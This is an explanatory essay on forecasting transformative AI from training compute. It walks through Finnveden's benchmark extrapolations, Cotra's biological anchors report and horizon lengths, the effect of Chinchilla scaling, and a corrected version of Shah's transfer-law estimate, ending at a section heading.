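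Finnveden extended the trends with straight lines and logistic curves. The straight lines would probably be too optimistic above 90%, because progress should slow near the maximum. The logistic curves were more likely to be too pessimistic, since they assumed the slowdown would begin soon. To convert loss into compute, Finnveden used the formula of Kaplan and colleagues to find the combination of model size and data that reached each loss with the least compute, assuming a single pass through the data. A dollar bought about 2.4 × 10^17 FLOP.

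By this estimate, near-perfect scores required at least three orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-3. Finnveden thought it more likely than not that models would reach them after an increase of five to six orders of magnitude. The table compares these projections with later models, all at the 2020 price of compute. The costs are therefore useful only for comparison and will differ from what developers paid.

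| | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost at the 2020 price |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10^23 | $1.3 million |
| PaLM (2022) | 2.5 × 10^24 | $11 million |
| PaLM 2 (2023), from leaked figures | 7 × 10^24 | $31 million |
| GPT-4 (2023), Epoch AI's estimate | 2 × 10^25 | $83 million |
| Near-perfect scores, at the earliest | 3 × 10^26 | About $1 billion |
| Near-perfect scores, more likely than not | 3 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 | $100 billion to $1 trillion |

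Finnveden expected the actual cost to be much lower. Better software, partly offset by possible data shortages, might reduce it to between $10 billion and $100 billion, and five to ten years of falling hardware prices might reduce it further, to between $1 billion and $10 billion.

### How the extrapolation fared

Finnveden (2023) later gathered the forecast and two updates in a series. The first update added Google's PaLM, and the second added PaLM 2 and GPT-4. Both PaLM models were roughly on trend. OpenAI had reported GPT-4's results on only four of the more than twenty benchmarks, and the average of those was also on trend. GPT-4 did better than expected on school science questions, worse on two tests of reading and common sense, and about as expected on a test of everyday events.

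This supports the method over a modest increase in compute. GPT-4 used about 60 times as much compute as GPT-3, while near-perfect scores were projected to require at least a thousand times as much. The result is also not a clean test of the 2020 projection, because the second update used the Chinchilla formula to estimate loss and included PaLM when fitting the curves. GPT-4 had nearly reached the maximum on the four benchmarks, so further improvement would be hard to measure with them. Finnveden had expected better algorithms and fine-tuning to put GPT-4 above a trend based on raw compute, so an average result was slightly disappointing.

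The revised outlook was nevertheless close to the original. In 2023 Finnveden estimated from the updated curves that a 90% score would take about one order of magnitude more compute than GPT-4 (2 × 10^26 FLOP) and a 95% score about three (2 × 10^28 FLOP), near the two thresholds from 2020. The expectation about data also held up. Finnveden had estimated that the largest public collection of web text contained about a trillion tokens, but thought developers could find at least ten times more if they wanted to. PaLM 2 was reportedly trained on 3.6 trillion.

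The economic effect of near-perfect scores is harder to predict. Finnveden thought that a model with such scores could easily be adapted to customer service, routine assistant work and parts of research assistance, but would probably not automate most human work. The benchmarks consist of short questions, so even a perfect score would not be direct evidence that a model could make long-term plans or come up with new scientific ideas. Measures such as METR's time horizon, which is based on how long tasks take a skilled person, are more relevant to the forecast.

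Finnveden used Cotra's draft report to connect the short questions to longer work. Cotra assumed that a network needs about as many parameters to match people at short tasks as at long ones, and only the amount of training differs. Under that assumption, the model size at which benchmark scores approach their maximum is also a guess at the size needed for transformative AI. That size was close to Cotra's median, which Finnveden took as some evidence that the median was roughly right. But Cotra's 80% interval ran from 3 × 10^11 to 10^18 parameters, so many other results would have fallen within it too.

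The Chinchilla results then lowered the compute requirement in Finnveden's forecast and raised it in Cotra's. Finnveden's forecast starts from a target loss, which a model with a better balance of size and data can reach with less compute. Cotra's starts from a model size based on the human brain, and under the new scaling laws a model of a given size should be trained on far more data. In the discussion of *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"*, Finnveden put the new ratio of data to parameters into a copy of Cotra's model, which raised the median compute requirement by about 2.5 orders of magnitude, or roughly 300-fold.

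## How Cotra's 2020 report estimates the compute needed

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) bases its estimate of the compute needed for transformative AI (TAI) on the human brain, whereas Finnveden worked back from test scores to a loss, and from the loss to compute. Cotra first estimated how much compute it would take, with the methods of 2020, to train a single model whose copies could together transform the world economy. She then estimated when a developer could afford that much. In a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, she gave a concrete test for "transform", which was that the economy would double about every two and a half years instead of every 25. She published the report as a draft and warned in the announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*, that the numbers were "very much in flux".

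Most of the report's scenarios use one formula:

training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model does per second of human-speed thinking, and P is its number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of data points it has to learn from, where K and α are constants. H is the effective horizon length, the time the model must run to get one data point. This follows the same logic as the 6ND rule, except that a data point can last much longer than a token.

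### From a brain to a model

Cotra relied on a study by a colleague, Joe Carlsmith, to estimate the brain's computing power. The central estimate is 10^15 FLOP per second. The brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons. Each fires about once a second, and the estimate counts each firing as one to ten operations. Neurons also do some processing, but synapses outnumber them about a thousand to one, so a neuron would have to do a thousand times as much computation as a synapse to change the total much. Cotra told Filan that critics of this estimate usually suspect that the brain does more computation than that, somewhere nobody has properly examined.

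Cotra estimates how much computation a transformative model would do by adjusting her estimate for the brain in two ways. The model could lack some human abilities, which might reduce the computation needed by a factor of ten. But human designs tend to be less efficient than natural ones, perhaps by a factor of a hundred. Eyes, for example, take fewer resources to make than cameras and resolve more detail, although solar panels convert sunlight more efficiently than leaves. Her median estimate is therefore ten times the brain's computation, or 10^16 FLOP per subjective second.

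A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much as a person does in one second. For a language model, that is the time it takes to process three or four words, according to Epoch AI's explainer of the report. Running a model at a thousand times human speed multiplies its computation per second by a thousand but doesn't change its computation per subjective second.

Cotra estimated the number of parameters by dividing the model's FLOP per second by the FLOP per second used for each parameter. In common types of network, each parameter takes part in 1 to 100 operations every time the model produces an output. Matching human speech and reactions takes between one output every ten seconds and ten outputs a second. Together these ranges give 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, and so between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters. Cotra used a value of about 30, which gives a median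 of 3 × 10^14 parameters, close to the number of synapses in the brain and about 1,700 times the number in GPT-3.

### How many data points

Theory suggests that the data a model needs grows in direct proportion to its size, which would make α equal to 1. Kaplan and colleagues had found 0.37 or 0.74 for language models, depending on the measure, and evidence from a wider range of problems suggested 1.39. Cotra gave more weight to the language results, because they concern the data needed to reach a given level of performance, and chose a median of 0.8. At that value, a model ten times larger needs 6.3 times as many data points. Each data point also takes ten times as much compute to process, so the total compute rises 63-fold.

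Cotra illustrates the formula with a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. She guessed that it would need at least 3 billion parameters and 10^11 FLOP per subjective second, which puts it between a bee and a mouse. With K set at 1,700, it needs about 6.5 × 10^10 data points. Since people take hours to learn a new game, she assumed that one data point takes an hour of play, or 3,600 subjective seconds. Training would then take about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. At 10^17 FLOP per dollar, an optimistic price for 2020, it would cost $200 million, so she was not surprised that nobody had done it. With data points one second long, the same training would have cost about $60,000.

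For the transformative model, the same constants give 6.5 × 10^14 data points. The report's median results imply fewer, between 3 × 10^13 and 3 × 10^14, probably because the report combines whole probability distributions instead of multiplying medians. Some discussions of the report use an even lower figure, about 10^13. At 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, training would take H × 10^29 FLOP with the lowest figure and H × 6.5 × 10^30 with the highest. About H × 10^30 fits the report's medians best.

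### What counts as one data point

The effective horizon length is the amount of data a model must process, on average, before it is possible to tell whether a small change made the model better or worse. A language model gets this feedback after every token, because the text contains the correct next token. A model playing the strategy game StarCraft gets it when the game ends, perhaps after ten minutes. A student who works on a hard problem for an hour and then looks up the answer gets feedback once an hour. In evolution, the feedback comes once per lifetime and depends on whether the animal reproduces.

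The student may write dozens of lines during that hour, but nothing shows which of them were good until the answer is available. The attempt therefore yields one piece of feedback and counts as one data point, even though it takes a full hour of computation.

The horizon can be shorter than the task. A typical game of Dota takes about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's model learned to play well with a horizon of about 2 minutes. According to Cotra, the model's superb fast combat made up for its mediocre strategy.

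Long horizons also differ from noisy feedback, although both increase the compute required. An image classifier that gets feedback on only half its guesses needs more images, but it can process them all in parallel. A model that has to boil water, make coffee and pour it must finish the steps in order before anyone can judge the result. Cotra was willing to assume that future tasks would be about as noisy as current ones, but not that their horizons would be about as short. Horizons in game-playing systems had already grown from seconds to minutes between 2015 and 2020.

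In the formula, compute grows in direct proportion to H. Cotra draws her intuition for this from clean, artificial cases. If researchers inserted a blank screen after every frame of a video game, each attempt would take twice as many steps, and she would expect training to need twice the compute.

Cotra called the horizon H her biggest source of uncertainty, and considered any value from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible. She divided these values into three ranges, each covering a factor of 1,000, and treated every order of magnitude within a range as equally likely.

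| Horizon | Range of H (subjective seconds) | In everyday units | Median H | Median training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 to 10^3 | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 10^31 |
| Medium | 10^3 to 10^6 | 17 minutes to 12 days | 9 hours | 3 × 10^34 |
| Long | 10^6 to 10^9 | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | 10^38 |

Changing H can therefore change the estimate by nine orders of magnitude, even with the same model and number of data points. At 10^17 FLOP per dollar, the short-horizon median would have cost $100 trillion in 2020, and the long-horizon median would have cost ten million times as much.

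### Why the decisive tasks might need long attempts

Cotra argued for long horizons because neural networks learn slowly. The StarCraft system AlphaStar trained for 400,000 subjective years to reach a level that professional players reach in a few years. GPT-3 was trained on the equivalent of about 3,000 years of reading and was still much less useful than a person in almost any job. A model that could replace people across the economy, or do the hardest parts of research, would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. Since the standard training algorithm had not become much more efficient in decades, Cotra thought developers would probably have to train a model to be a good learner, an approach called meta-learning.

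Animals' ability to learn seems to have evolved in a similar way. Each generation, lasting months or years, provided one round of feedback on which brains learned better. If training a good learner requires feedback on the same timescale, each data point also lasts months or years.

But developers might avoid such long attempts in several ways. Human judges could reward a model immediately for steps that are likely to help later, or the model could imitate experts. A model could also learn short steps of reasoning, chain many of them together to reach a better decision, and then learn to produce that decision directly, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games. Some skills learned on short tasks may also carry over to longer ones. For example, a model that has learned the rules of arithmetic can add numbers longer than any it has practised on. Cotra expected these methods to take years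 of work, so she thought horizons of a few minutes would be more plausible in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020.

### Where transfer comes in

A real training run would mix short and long data points, and the total compute depends on their average length. That average depends on how much the model learns about long tasks from the short data points. Cotra describes three views of this but gives no formula fitted to experiments for any of them.

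The first view is that a model learns nearly all the concepts it needs by predicting what comes next and can then learn other skills with very little fine-tuning, so the average horizon stays short. The second view is that some fixed share of the data, say 1% or 10%, must have a long horizon. Even 1% would greatly increase the compute needed, because if one data point in a hundred lasts a year, the average horizon is at least 3.65 days, which is already in the medium range.

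The third view is that short-horizon skills transfer partially. A simple model of this uses horizons that increase tenfold at each step, from one second to 10^9 seconds. A share q of the data has the shortest horizon, a share q of the remaining data has the next shortest, and so on, with whatever is left at the longest horizon. Cotra calculated an average horizon of 4.4 years for q = 0.2 and 15 minutes for q = 0.8. The same calculation gives about two seconds for q = 0.95.

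The average is this sensitive because each step up makes the data points ten times longer and multiplies their number by 1 − q. When q is above 0.9, the number falls faster than the length rises, so the short data points account for most of the compute, while the longest ones do when q is below 0.9. A forecaster would need to know which case applies to real training, and Cotra had no measurements to settle it. She told Filan that nobody had directly studied effective horizon length, and that such a study was the most valuable thing scaling researchers could do for these forecasts.

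Cotra's probabilities for the three horizon ranges therefore take the place of a transfer law. The more transfer a forecaster expects, the more weight they put on short horizons. The weights also have to cover everything else that might shorten the horizon, such as better feedback or breaking tasks into steps, so we can't infer from them how much transfer Cotra herself expected. She began the project leaning towards long horizons and ended very uncertain, and found that intuitions about this question drove much of the disagreement over timelines. Karnofsky thinks the report is definitely too conservative about which tasks a model must train on.

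In the interview, Cotra discussed puzzle games that take a good player an hour per level and give no score along the way. She said she would put much more weight on short horizons if a model learned such a game with much less compute than an hour-long horizon implies, and less weight on them if it took more compute than that.

### Six anchors and their weights

The three horizon ranges are among the report's six "biological anchors", which are different ways of estimating the compute from something in nature. All the medians below assume 2020 methods.

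| Anchor | What it assumes | Median compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A model learns about as efficiently as a growing child, with an allowance for worse design | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized model, data points of seconds to minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, data points of 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized model, data points of minutes to days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
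| Long horizon | Brain-sized model, data points of weeks to decades | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | As much computation as all animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More compute than any anchor predicts | – | 10% |

For the lifetime and evolution anchors, Cotra estimated total compute directly instead of using the formula. A brain doing 10^15 FLOP per second for its first 32 years, about 10^9 seconds, does 10^24 FLOP. Cotra raised this about a thousandfold because existing models needed far more experience than a person gets in a lifetime. For evolution, she assumed that about 10^21 creatures were alive at any time, each with a brain doing roughly as much computation as a tiny worm's (10^4 FLOP per second). Over 10^16 seconds, that comes to 10^41 FLOP.

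Cotra thought that if 10^24 FLOP were enough to train a transformative model, a company would already have trained one, because it would have cost only about $10 million. She therefore ruled out anything below the 10^23 FLOP used for AlphaStar and lowered the probability of values between 10^23 and 10^27. These adjustments removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's. People who expected transformative AI within about five years objected that markets are not that efficient.

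The genome anchor sets the parameter count at 7.5 × 10^8, the number of bytes in the human genome, instead of 3 × 10^14. Cotra doubted that anyone could soon design such a compact model. The anchor's reasoning implied that a system that learns new video games would have cost only a few million dollars, but nobody had built one. She found the anchor more plausible as a guess about transfer. The results of many generations of evolution fit in a small genome, so perhaps the part of intelligence that requires long attempts to learn is also small, and a model can learn the rest from short ones.

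Cotra treated the long-horizon anchor as a cautious default because it assumes no shortcuts. She estimated about an 80% chance that the compute it calls for, or less, would be enough. She gave the most weight to medium horizons because shortening a horizon from months to hours seemed easier than shortening it to seconds. She acknowledged that the weights are the most subjective part of the exercise. Weighting all the anchors equally gives a similar median date but a considerably different chance of transformative AI within five or ten years.

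### From compute to a date

Cotra's 2020 report treats the probability of transformative AI by a given year as the probability that the compute required to train it by then is no more than the largest affordable training run would use. Three trends narrow the gap between the compute required and the compute that is affordable.

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed. Cotra assumed that the requirement halves every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor, with less room for improvement where the estimate is already low. OpenAI had measured a halving every 16 months on an image recognition benchmark, but researchers were working directly on that benchmark, so she expected slower progress on a task nobody could yet attempt. She considered algorithmic progress the least well understood of the three trends.

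Cotra also assumed that the price of computation halves every two and a half years, with a total improvement of about six orders of magnitude by 2100, half as many as in the previous 75 years. In the report, spending on the largest training run reaches $1 billion in 2025, then doubles every two and a half years until it levels off around 2050 at 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, reports that Cotra underestimated the combined growth.

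At these rates, a difference of nine orders of magnitude in required compute changes the date by a few decades. In 2025, $1 billion would buy about 4 × 10^26 FLOP. If the requirement halves every three years, as Cotra assumed for short horizons, the gap between required and affordable compute shrinks by a factor of about 2.2 a year. If these trends don't slow, the median short-horizon requirement becomes affordable around 2036. Each further factor of 1,000 in H adds about nine years, or about 13 once spending has levelled off.

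With all the anchors combined, the model gives a median of 2052. According to Epoch AI, it puts the chance of affordable compute at about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Affordable compute doesn't guarantee transformative AI, because developers may lack suitable data or training environments, and work could stall for other reasons. It could also arrive sooner, for example through several specialised systems that need less compute than one general model. Cotra judged that these considerations roughly cancel out and rounded the median to 2050. (In 2022 she moved it to 2040.)

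Cotra considered median dates for transformative AI from 2040 to 2080 plausible. The choice of inputs makes a larger difference for earlier dates. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* cites her probabilities of transformative AI by 2036 as 2% with conservative inputs, 18% with her best guesses and 45% with aggressive ones.

### What Chinchilla changes

Cotra's data requirement relied on scaling laws that Hoffmann and colleagues corrected two years later. At their ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 3 × 10^14 parameters needs 6 × 10^15 tokens. This is nine times what the constants in the video-game example give, 20 to 200 times what the report's medians imply, and 600 times the 10^13 data points that some discussions of the report use. Using 10^13 data points would mean one for every 30 parameters. When Finnveden reran a copy of Cotra's model, the median compute rose about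 300-fold, which is in the upper part of the range from 9 to 600.

At the growth rates above, a ninefold increase delays the date by about three years and a 600-fold increase by about eight. The correction is most reliable for short horizons, because Hoffmann and colleagues measured next-token prediction. Their ratio doesn't show how many hour-long attempts are needed per parameter.

A good reply to this objection is that brains need not have the balance of size and data that Hoffmann and colleagues recommend. That balance minimises training compute, whereas a brain can have a great many synapses but only one lifetime in which to learn. It has at least 100,000 synapses for every second of a person's first 32 years. Unless evolution counts as part of the training, the brain looks like a very large network trained on very little data. A developer who can collect more data might match it with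 a smaller network.

The refitted Chinchilla formula predicts that a model with 3 × 10^14 parameters trained on 10^13 tokens would reach the same loss as a model with about 3.4 × 10^12 parameters trained on 5.2 × 10^13 tokens. The second model is almost 90 times smaller and takes 17 times less compute to train, which is the least compute that can reach that loss under the formula. In this case, the Chinchilla results would lower the compute requirement instead of raising it. The reduction depends heavily on how much data the original model is trained on. With the 6.5 × 10^14 data points from Cotra's constants, the original model is already close to the best balance of parameters and data, and compute falls by only about a quarter.

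Developers already train many models on far more data than is compute-optimal, and *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) reports scaling laws that predict the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 32 times the Chinchilla amount of data. The trade-off between size and data is therefore fairly predictable for web text at this scale. The calculation for a brain-sized model extends the formula to networks almost 20,000 times larger than any in the original experiments. It also assumes that models with the same loss have the same abilities, whereas Cotra chose the brain's size because the brain is the only network known to be capable of everything people do.

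## The calculation that puts the transfer law into Cotra's estimate

In early 2021 Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, used the Python transfer law to estimate how much compute pretraining could save in Cotra's framework. His calculation is a short comment under *Draft report on AI timelines*, and it seems to be the only explicit attempt to combine the two. Shah called it "bogus" and didn't let it change his forecast much. It gives a 16-fold saving, but leaves out a factor that turns the saving into a loss.

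Shah had already adopted Cotra's model with some changes, which gave a median of about 2055. He put 30% of his weight on short horizons, 40% on medium and 10% on long, compared with Cotra's 20%, 30% and 15%. He doubted that even scientific research needs very long horizons. If a scientist takes a year to produce the equivalent of one data point, that is about 2,000 working hours, or 7 million seconds, near the bottom of Cotra's long range. He also thought that a model could learn most of a long task by first predicting plentiful data. The transfer law offered a way to quantify this second reason.

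### Shah's estimate, line by line

Shah started from a model with 3 × 10^14 parameters that needs 10^13 data points. Let M be the compute for training it from scratch on a task with a short horizon. He assumed that the transformative task has a horizon 10^7 times longer, which is about four months if the short horizon is one second. Training from scratch on the transformative task then takes 10^7 × M.

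He assumed that the law for transfer from English to Python also holds, with the same constants, for transfer from the short task to the long one. Under that law, larger models benefit more from pretraining, so a developer could make the model c times larger, pretrain it on data from the short task and fine-tune it on fewer attempts at the long one. The aim is to find the c that gives the lowest total.

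If the amount of data grows as c^0.8, using Cotra's median exponent, and the compute per data point grows in proportion to c, pretraining takes c^1.8 × M compute.

For the long task, Shah kept the target at 10^13 effective data points and wanted nearly all of them to come from transfer:

1.9 × 10^4 × D_F^0.18 × (3 × 10^14 × c)^0.38 = 10^13

Solving for the number of real long attempts gives

D_F = 7.74 × 10^17 × c^−2.1

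The exponent on c is 0.38/0.18, the size exponent divided by the data exponent. At c = 1 the formula gives far more attempts than training from scratch requires, because it assumes that transfer supplies the whole target. The formula is only useful once the model is much larger.

A full set of 10^13 long attempts costs 10^7 × M, so Shah charged D_F attempts in proportion:

total = M × (c^1.8 + 7.74 × 10^11 × c^−2.1)

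The first term rises with c and the second falls. Setting the derivative to zero gives c^3.9 = (2.1/1.8) × 7.74 × 10^11, so c = 1,163. Pretraining then takes about 3.3 × 10^5 × M and the long task about 2.8 × 10^5 × M. The total is roughly 6 × 10^5 × M, about one-sixteenth of the 10^7 × M needed to train from scratch. The model would have 3.5 × 10^17 parameters and need about 3% as many long attempts as training from scratch.

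Before the calculation, Shah had estimated in his notes that the likely saving was "a couple of orders of magnitude", so he concluded that "my timelines don't change much". The effect would have been modest even if he had not expected a saving. At the growth rates in Cotra's report, a 16-fold saving brings a date forward by three or four years, and this saving applies to a scenario near the bottom of the long range, to which Shah gave little weight.

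He listed three caveats. Nothing suggests that the constants for transformative AI match those for fine-tuning on code, and other values could change the conclusion completely. The law might not hold for such large models. There are also many other reasons to favour short and medium horizons, so the case for them does not depend on this estimate.

### The cost of running a larger model

The first term of Shah's total counts both the extra data and the extra size of the model. The second counts only the number of long attempts, as if each one still ran on the original model. But a model c times larger takes c times as much compute for every second of an attempt, in fine-tuning as in pretraining. With that factor restored, the total is

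total = M × (c^1.8 + 7.74 × 10^11 × c^−1.1)

At Shah's optimum of c = 1,163, this comes to about 3 × 10^8 × M, around 30 times the compute needed to train from scratch. The best enlargement is now around 10,000-fold, which takes about 4.4 × 10^7 × M. That is still more than four times the from-scratch compute, and pretraining alone accounts for 1.7 × 10^7 × M of the total.

This correction is a recalculation and does not come from Shah. As of April 2025, nobody had posted a correction in the discussion under the draft report.

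The next table shows both versions for several model sizes. It counts both real and transferred attempts towards the target (D_F + D_T = 10^13), so the figures differ slightly from those of the simplified formulas. Training requirements are in units of M, and training from scratch requires 10^7.

| Model enlarged by | Long attempts needed | Pretraining cost | Total as Shah counted it | Total with the larger model's running cost |
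|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 8.7 × 10^12 | 1 | 8.7 × 10^6 | 8.7 × 10^6 |
| 10 | 7.0 × 10^12 | 63 | 7.0 × 10^6 | 7.0 × 10^7 |
| 100 | 3.7 × 10^12 | 4,000 | 3.7 × 10^6 | 3.7 × 10^8 |
| 1,163 | 2.3 × 10^11 | 3.3 × 10^5 | 5.6 × 10^5 | 2.7 × 10^8 |
| 10,000 | 2.8 × 10^9 | 1.6 × 10^7 | 1.6 × 10^7 | 4.4 × 10^7 |

A tenfold larger model needs only a fifth fewer long attempts, and each takes ten times as much compute. But once transfer supplies nearly all the effective data, doubling the model's size cuts the number of long attempts by a factor of 4.3 and their total compute by a factor of 2.2. Each doubling also multiplies pretraining compute by 3.5, so a model large enough to make the long attempts feasible would take too much compute to pretrain.

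The largest saving in the last column, 13%, therefore comes from leaving the model at its original size. Even this choice applies the law outside the low-data regime in which Hernandez and colleagues fitted it, because the fine-tuning data is almost seven times the effective data transferred.

The constants for pretraining on a mix of English and other programming languages give a better result. With them, Shah's method would have given a 33-fold saving. Including the compute needed to run the model reduces the saving to about 2.5-fold, for a model 3,500 times larger that makes about 400 million long attempts. These constants would apply to the forecast if the pretraining data were about as close to the long task as Java and C are to Python. Nobody knows whether such data exists for a task like running a research project.

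### How small changes reverse the result

The corrected answer isn't strong evidence against transfer, because it is very sensitive to its inputs. The calculation finds the number of long attempts by raising the target to the power 1/0.18, or about 5.6, so halving the target cuts the number of attempts 47-fold. Any error in the law's coefficient is magnified by the same power.

The table below shows the best enlargement after changing one assumption at a time in the corrected calculation. Where the result is above 100%, a developer would not enlarge the model.

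| Assumption changed | Best enlargement | Cost compared with training from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 440% |
| Pretraining on text and other code | 3,500 | 39% |
| One data point equals three characters | 57,000 | 9,600% |
| Size exponent of 0.36 | 24,000 | 2,100% |
| Size exponent of 0.40 | 4,800 | 103% |
| Size exponent of 0.42 | 2,300 | 27% |
| Target of 10^12 effective data points | 130 | 0.2% |
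| Horizon 10^9 times longer than the short one | 50,000 | 75% |
| Same amount of pretraining data at every model size | 450,000 | 9% |

The target is uncertain because Shah kept it at 10^13 data points however large the model became. The from-scratch model in the comparison also grows with c, and Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models reach the same performance with fewer data points. An enlarged model should therefore need fewer than 10^13 data points to match the original one. With this correction, the break-even point would be about 6.5 × 10^12.

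Formulas for web text suggest that the target would not fall quite that far. Even an infinitely large model would need 8.5 × 10^12 data points to match the original under the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, or 7.3 × 10^12 under the refitted Chinchilla formula. The reduction is small because the original model, with only one data point for every 30 parameters, is already limited much more by its data than by its size. With these lower targets, enlarging the model would still take about 2.5 or 1.6 times as much compute as training from scratch. But neither formula has been tested on long tasks, and the margin is narrow.

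The unit of data matters even more. The law measures data in characters of Python, and Shah's calculation treats one character as equivalent to one attempt at a four-month task. A language model learns from tokens, which in code are about three characters long. If a long attempt corresponds to a token, the coefficient in the law falls from 19,000 to about 7,700. That alone reduces Shah's original 16-fold saving to less than twofold. In the corrected version, the enlarged model then needs nearly 100 times as much compute as training from scratch, and the text-and-code constants give a 20-fold increase in compute instead of a 2.5-fold saving. No unit is obviously right, because nobody has measured how many characters of text a long attempt is equivalent to.

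The calculation relies on the size exponent holding far outside the range of the experiments. The largest models that Hernandez and colleagues trained had around a billion parameters. Cotra's model is about 300,000 times larger, and the one at Shah's optimum is about 350 million times larger. The three alternative exponents in the table leave the law's prediction for a billion-parameter model unchanged, so they differ only in the extrapolation. Raising the exponent from 0.38 to 0.40 is enough to break even. An error of that size would be unsurprising, given how little the experiments were tuned.

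Shah's estimate of pretraining compute also rests on an assumption that the transfer law does not require. He made pretraining data grow with the model, as Cotra's formula requires, but Hernandez and colleagues pretrained all their models on the same text. Their size exponent therefore describes the benefit of a larger model when the amount of text stays fixed. If a developer could keep the text fixed, pretraining would need only c × M compute, and the corrected calculation would give a 12-fold saving. It would also require a model with more than 10^20 parameters, so the result is more useful as a sign of how far the formula has been extrapolated than as a guide to what a developer should do.

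### Reinforcement learning is not text prediction

The transfer law comes from next-token prediction, which provides far more information per token than the reinforcement learning that a four-month task would probably require. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, estimates that policy-gradient methods, a common type of reinforcement learning, learn about one bit from each attempt, however long the attempt is. Next-token prediction provides information at every token, so for attempts thousands of tokens long, reinforcement learning gets roughly a thousand times less information per token.

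This supports Cotra's practice of counting a whole attempt as a single data point. Typical text has a loss of about one bit per token, so a long attempt provides an amount of information closer to that of one token than to that of a whole document. But equal amounts of information need not be equally useful for learning a task, and the one-bit limit is specific to the method. Thinking Machines points out that a model that also learned to predict what it observes could get much more information from each attempt.

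Pretraining may also help in a way that no power law describes. If a model never succeeds at a task, every attempt earns the same reward and the model learns nothing. Pretraining that raises the success rate from zero to one in a hundred makes learning possible, whereas no realistic number of attempts would make it possible for a model trained from scratch. The effective data transferred would then be practically unlimited. This could matter more for long, difficult tasks than anything in Shah's formula.

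Reinforcement learning on pretrained models has so far used far fewer attempts than the forecast assumes. Thinking Machines calculates that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason this way, trained on 5.3 million attempts. That is about a two-millionth of the forecast's 10^13. The comparison is loose because the model is much smaller than Cotra's and its problems are much shorter than four months, but it shows how little reinforcement learning a model may need after extensive pretraining.

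### Would tuning 0.1% of the parameters need less data?

Soon after Shah's comment, another result seemed to point to a much larger saving. In *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*, Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) applied GPT-2, which had been trained only on text, to arithmetic, images and proteins. They froze the main body of the network and trained only the input and output layers, the position parameters and some scaling values within each layer. For images, they trained just 0.086% of the parameters. Across seven tasks, the frozen models performed about as well as transformers trained in full from scratch.

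In *How do scaling laws work for fine-tuning?* (April 2021), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked what this meant for Cotra's estimate. Cotra's framework ties the number of data points to the number of parameters. Kokotajlo asked whether fine-tuning only a thousandth of a model's parameters is like training a model a thousand times smaller, with a thousand times less data. (With Cotra's exponent of 0.8, it would be about 250 times less data.) He suspected that the answer was no, but did not know why.

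Shah guessed that the answer was mostly yes for the data, but thought it made little difference to timelines. Someone still has to pretrain the whole model, and his own calculation had included that pretraining. The frozen models were also not very strong, probably no better than much smaller models trained from scratch. To match a given from-scratch model, a developer might have to pretrain one 100 times larger and then tune 0.1% of it, although Shah stressed that he had made up these numbers. He added that Lu and colleagues had probably trained their models until they stopped improving, whereas the scaling laws describe the most efficient use of compute.

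Kokotajlo found the point about model size especially convincing, and the details of the experiment support it. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs to classify, the from-scratch transformer had three layers and scored 70.3%. The frozen model scored 68.2% with 12 layers and 72.1% with 36. Lu and colleagues kept the from-scratch models small because larger ones were unstable or overfitted. Shah therefore did not expect a from-scratch model of equal size to do better, and thought it might do worse.

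Much of the frozen models' success also did not come from pretraining. A 12-layer transformer with random frozen parameters scored 61.7% on the same photographs, only 6.5 points below the pretrained one. The pretrained model's score rose to 80.0% when Lu and colleagues also trained the feedforward layers and the last attention layer, but fell to 32.9% when they trained all the layers without adjusting the training settings for this. They recorded how many training steps the models took, not how the scores changed with the number of examples, so their results cannot be used to answer Kokotajlo's question about data.

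Charlie Steiner, another participant in the discussion, objected that compute would not fall with the number of tuned parameters, because every example still has to pass through the whole network. Kokotajlo agreed that the compute per example would not fall, but replied that there would be fewer examples. At 6N FLOP per data point, a thousandth of the data means a thousandth of the fine-tuning compute.

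Freezing most parameters does reduce the compute per example by nearly a third, because a third of the 6N FLOP is spent working out how to change each parameter. Thinking Machines calculates that LoRA, which trains only small added matrices, uses slightly more than two thirds of the compute of full fine-tuning per pass. Applying that reduction to the long attempts in the corrected calculation lowers the compute for the best enlarged model from 4.4 to 3.4 times that of training from scratch.

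Later evidence goes against the guess that tuning fewer parameters takes fewer examples. Thinking Machines fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models with LoRA matrices of many sizes, choosing the best learning rate for each. On small and medium-sized datasets, LoRA with enough capacity learned as much from each example as full fine-tuning did. With very small matrices, learning slowed once they ran out of capacity. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, about 3 million trainable parameters were enough to match full fine-tuning of a model with 8 billion, but training less than 0.04% as many parameters did not reduce the number of attempts needed.

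## Whether long tasks need proportionally more training

Cotra's formula and Shah's calculation both make training compute proportional to the effective horizon length, H. Each attempt at a longer task takes proportionally more compute, but it is much less certain that a model needs as many attempts at a long task as at a short one, especially if it has already learned a lot from short-horizon data.

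### Does the horizon belong to the task or to the training?

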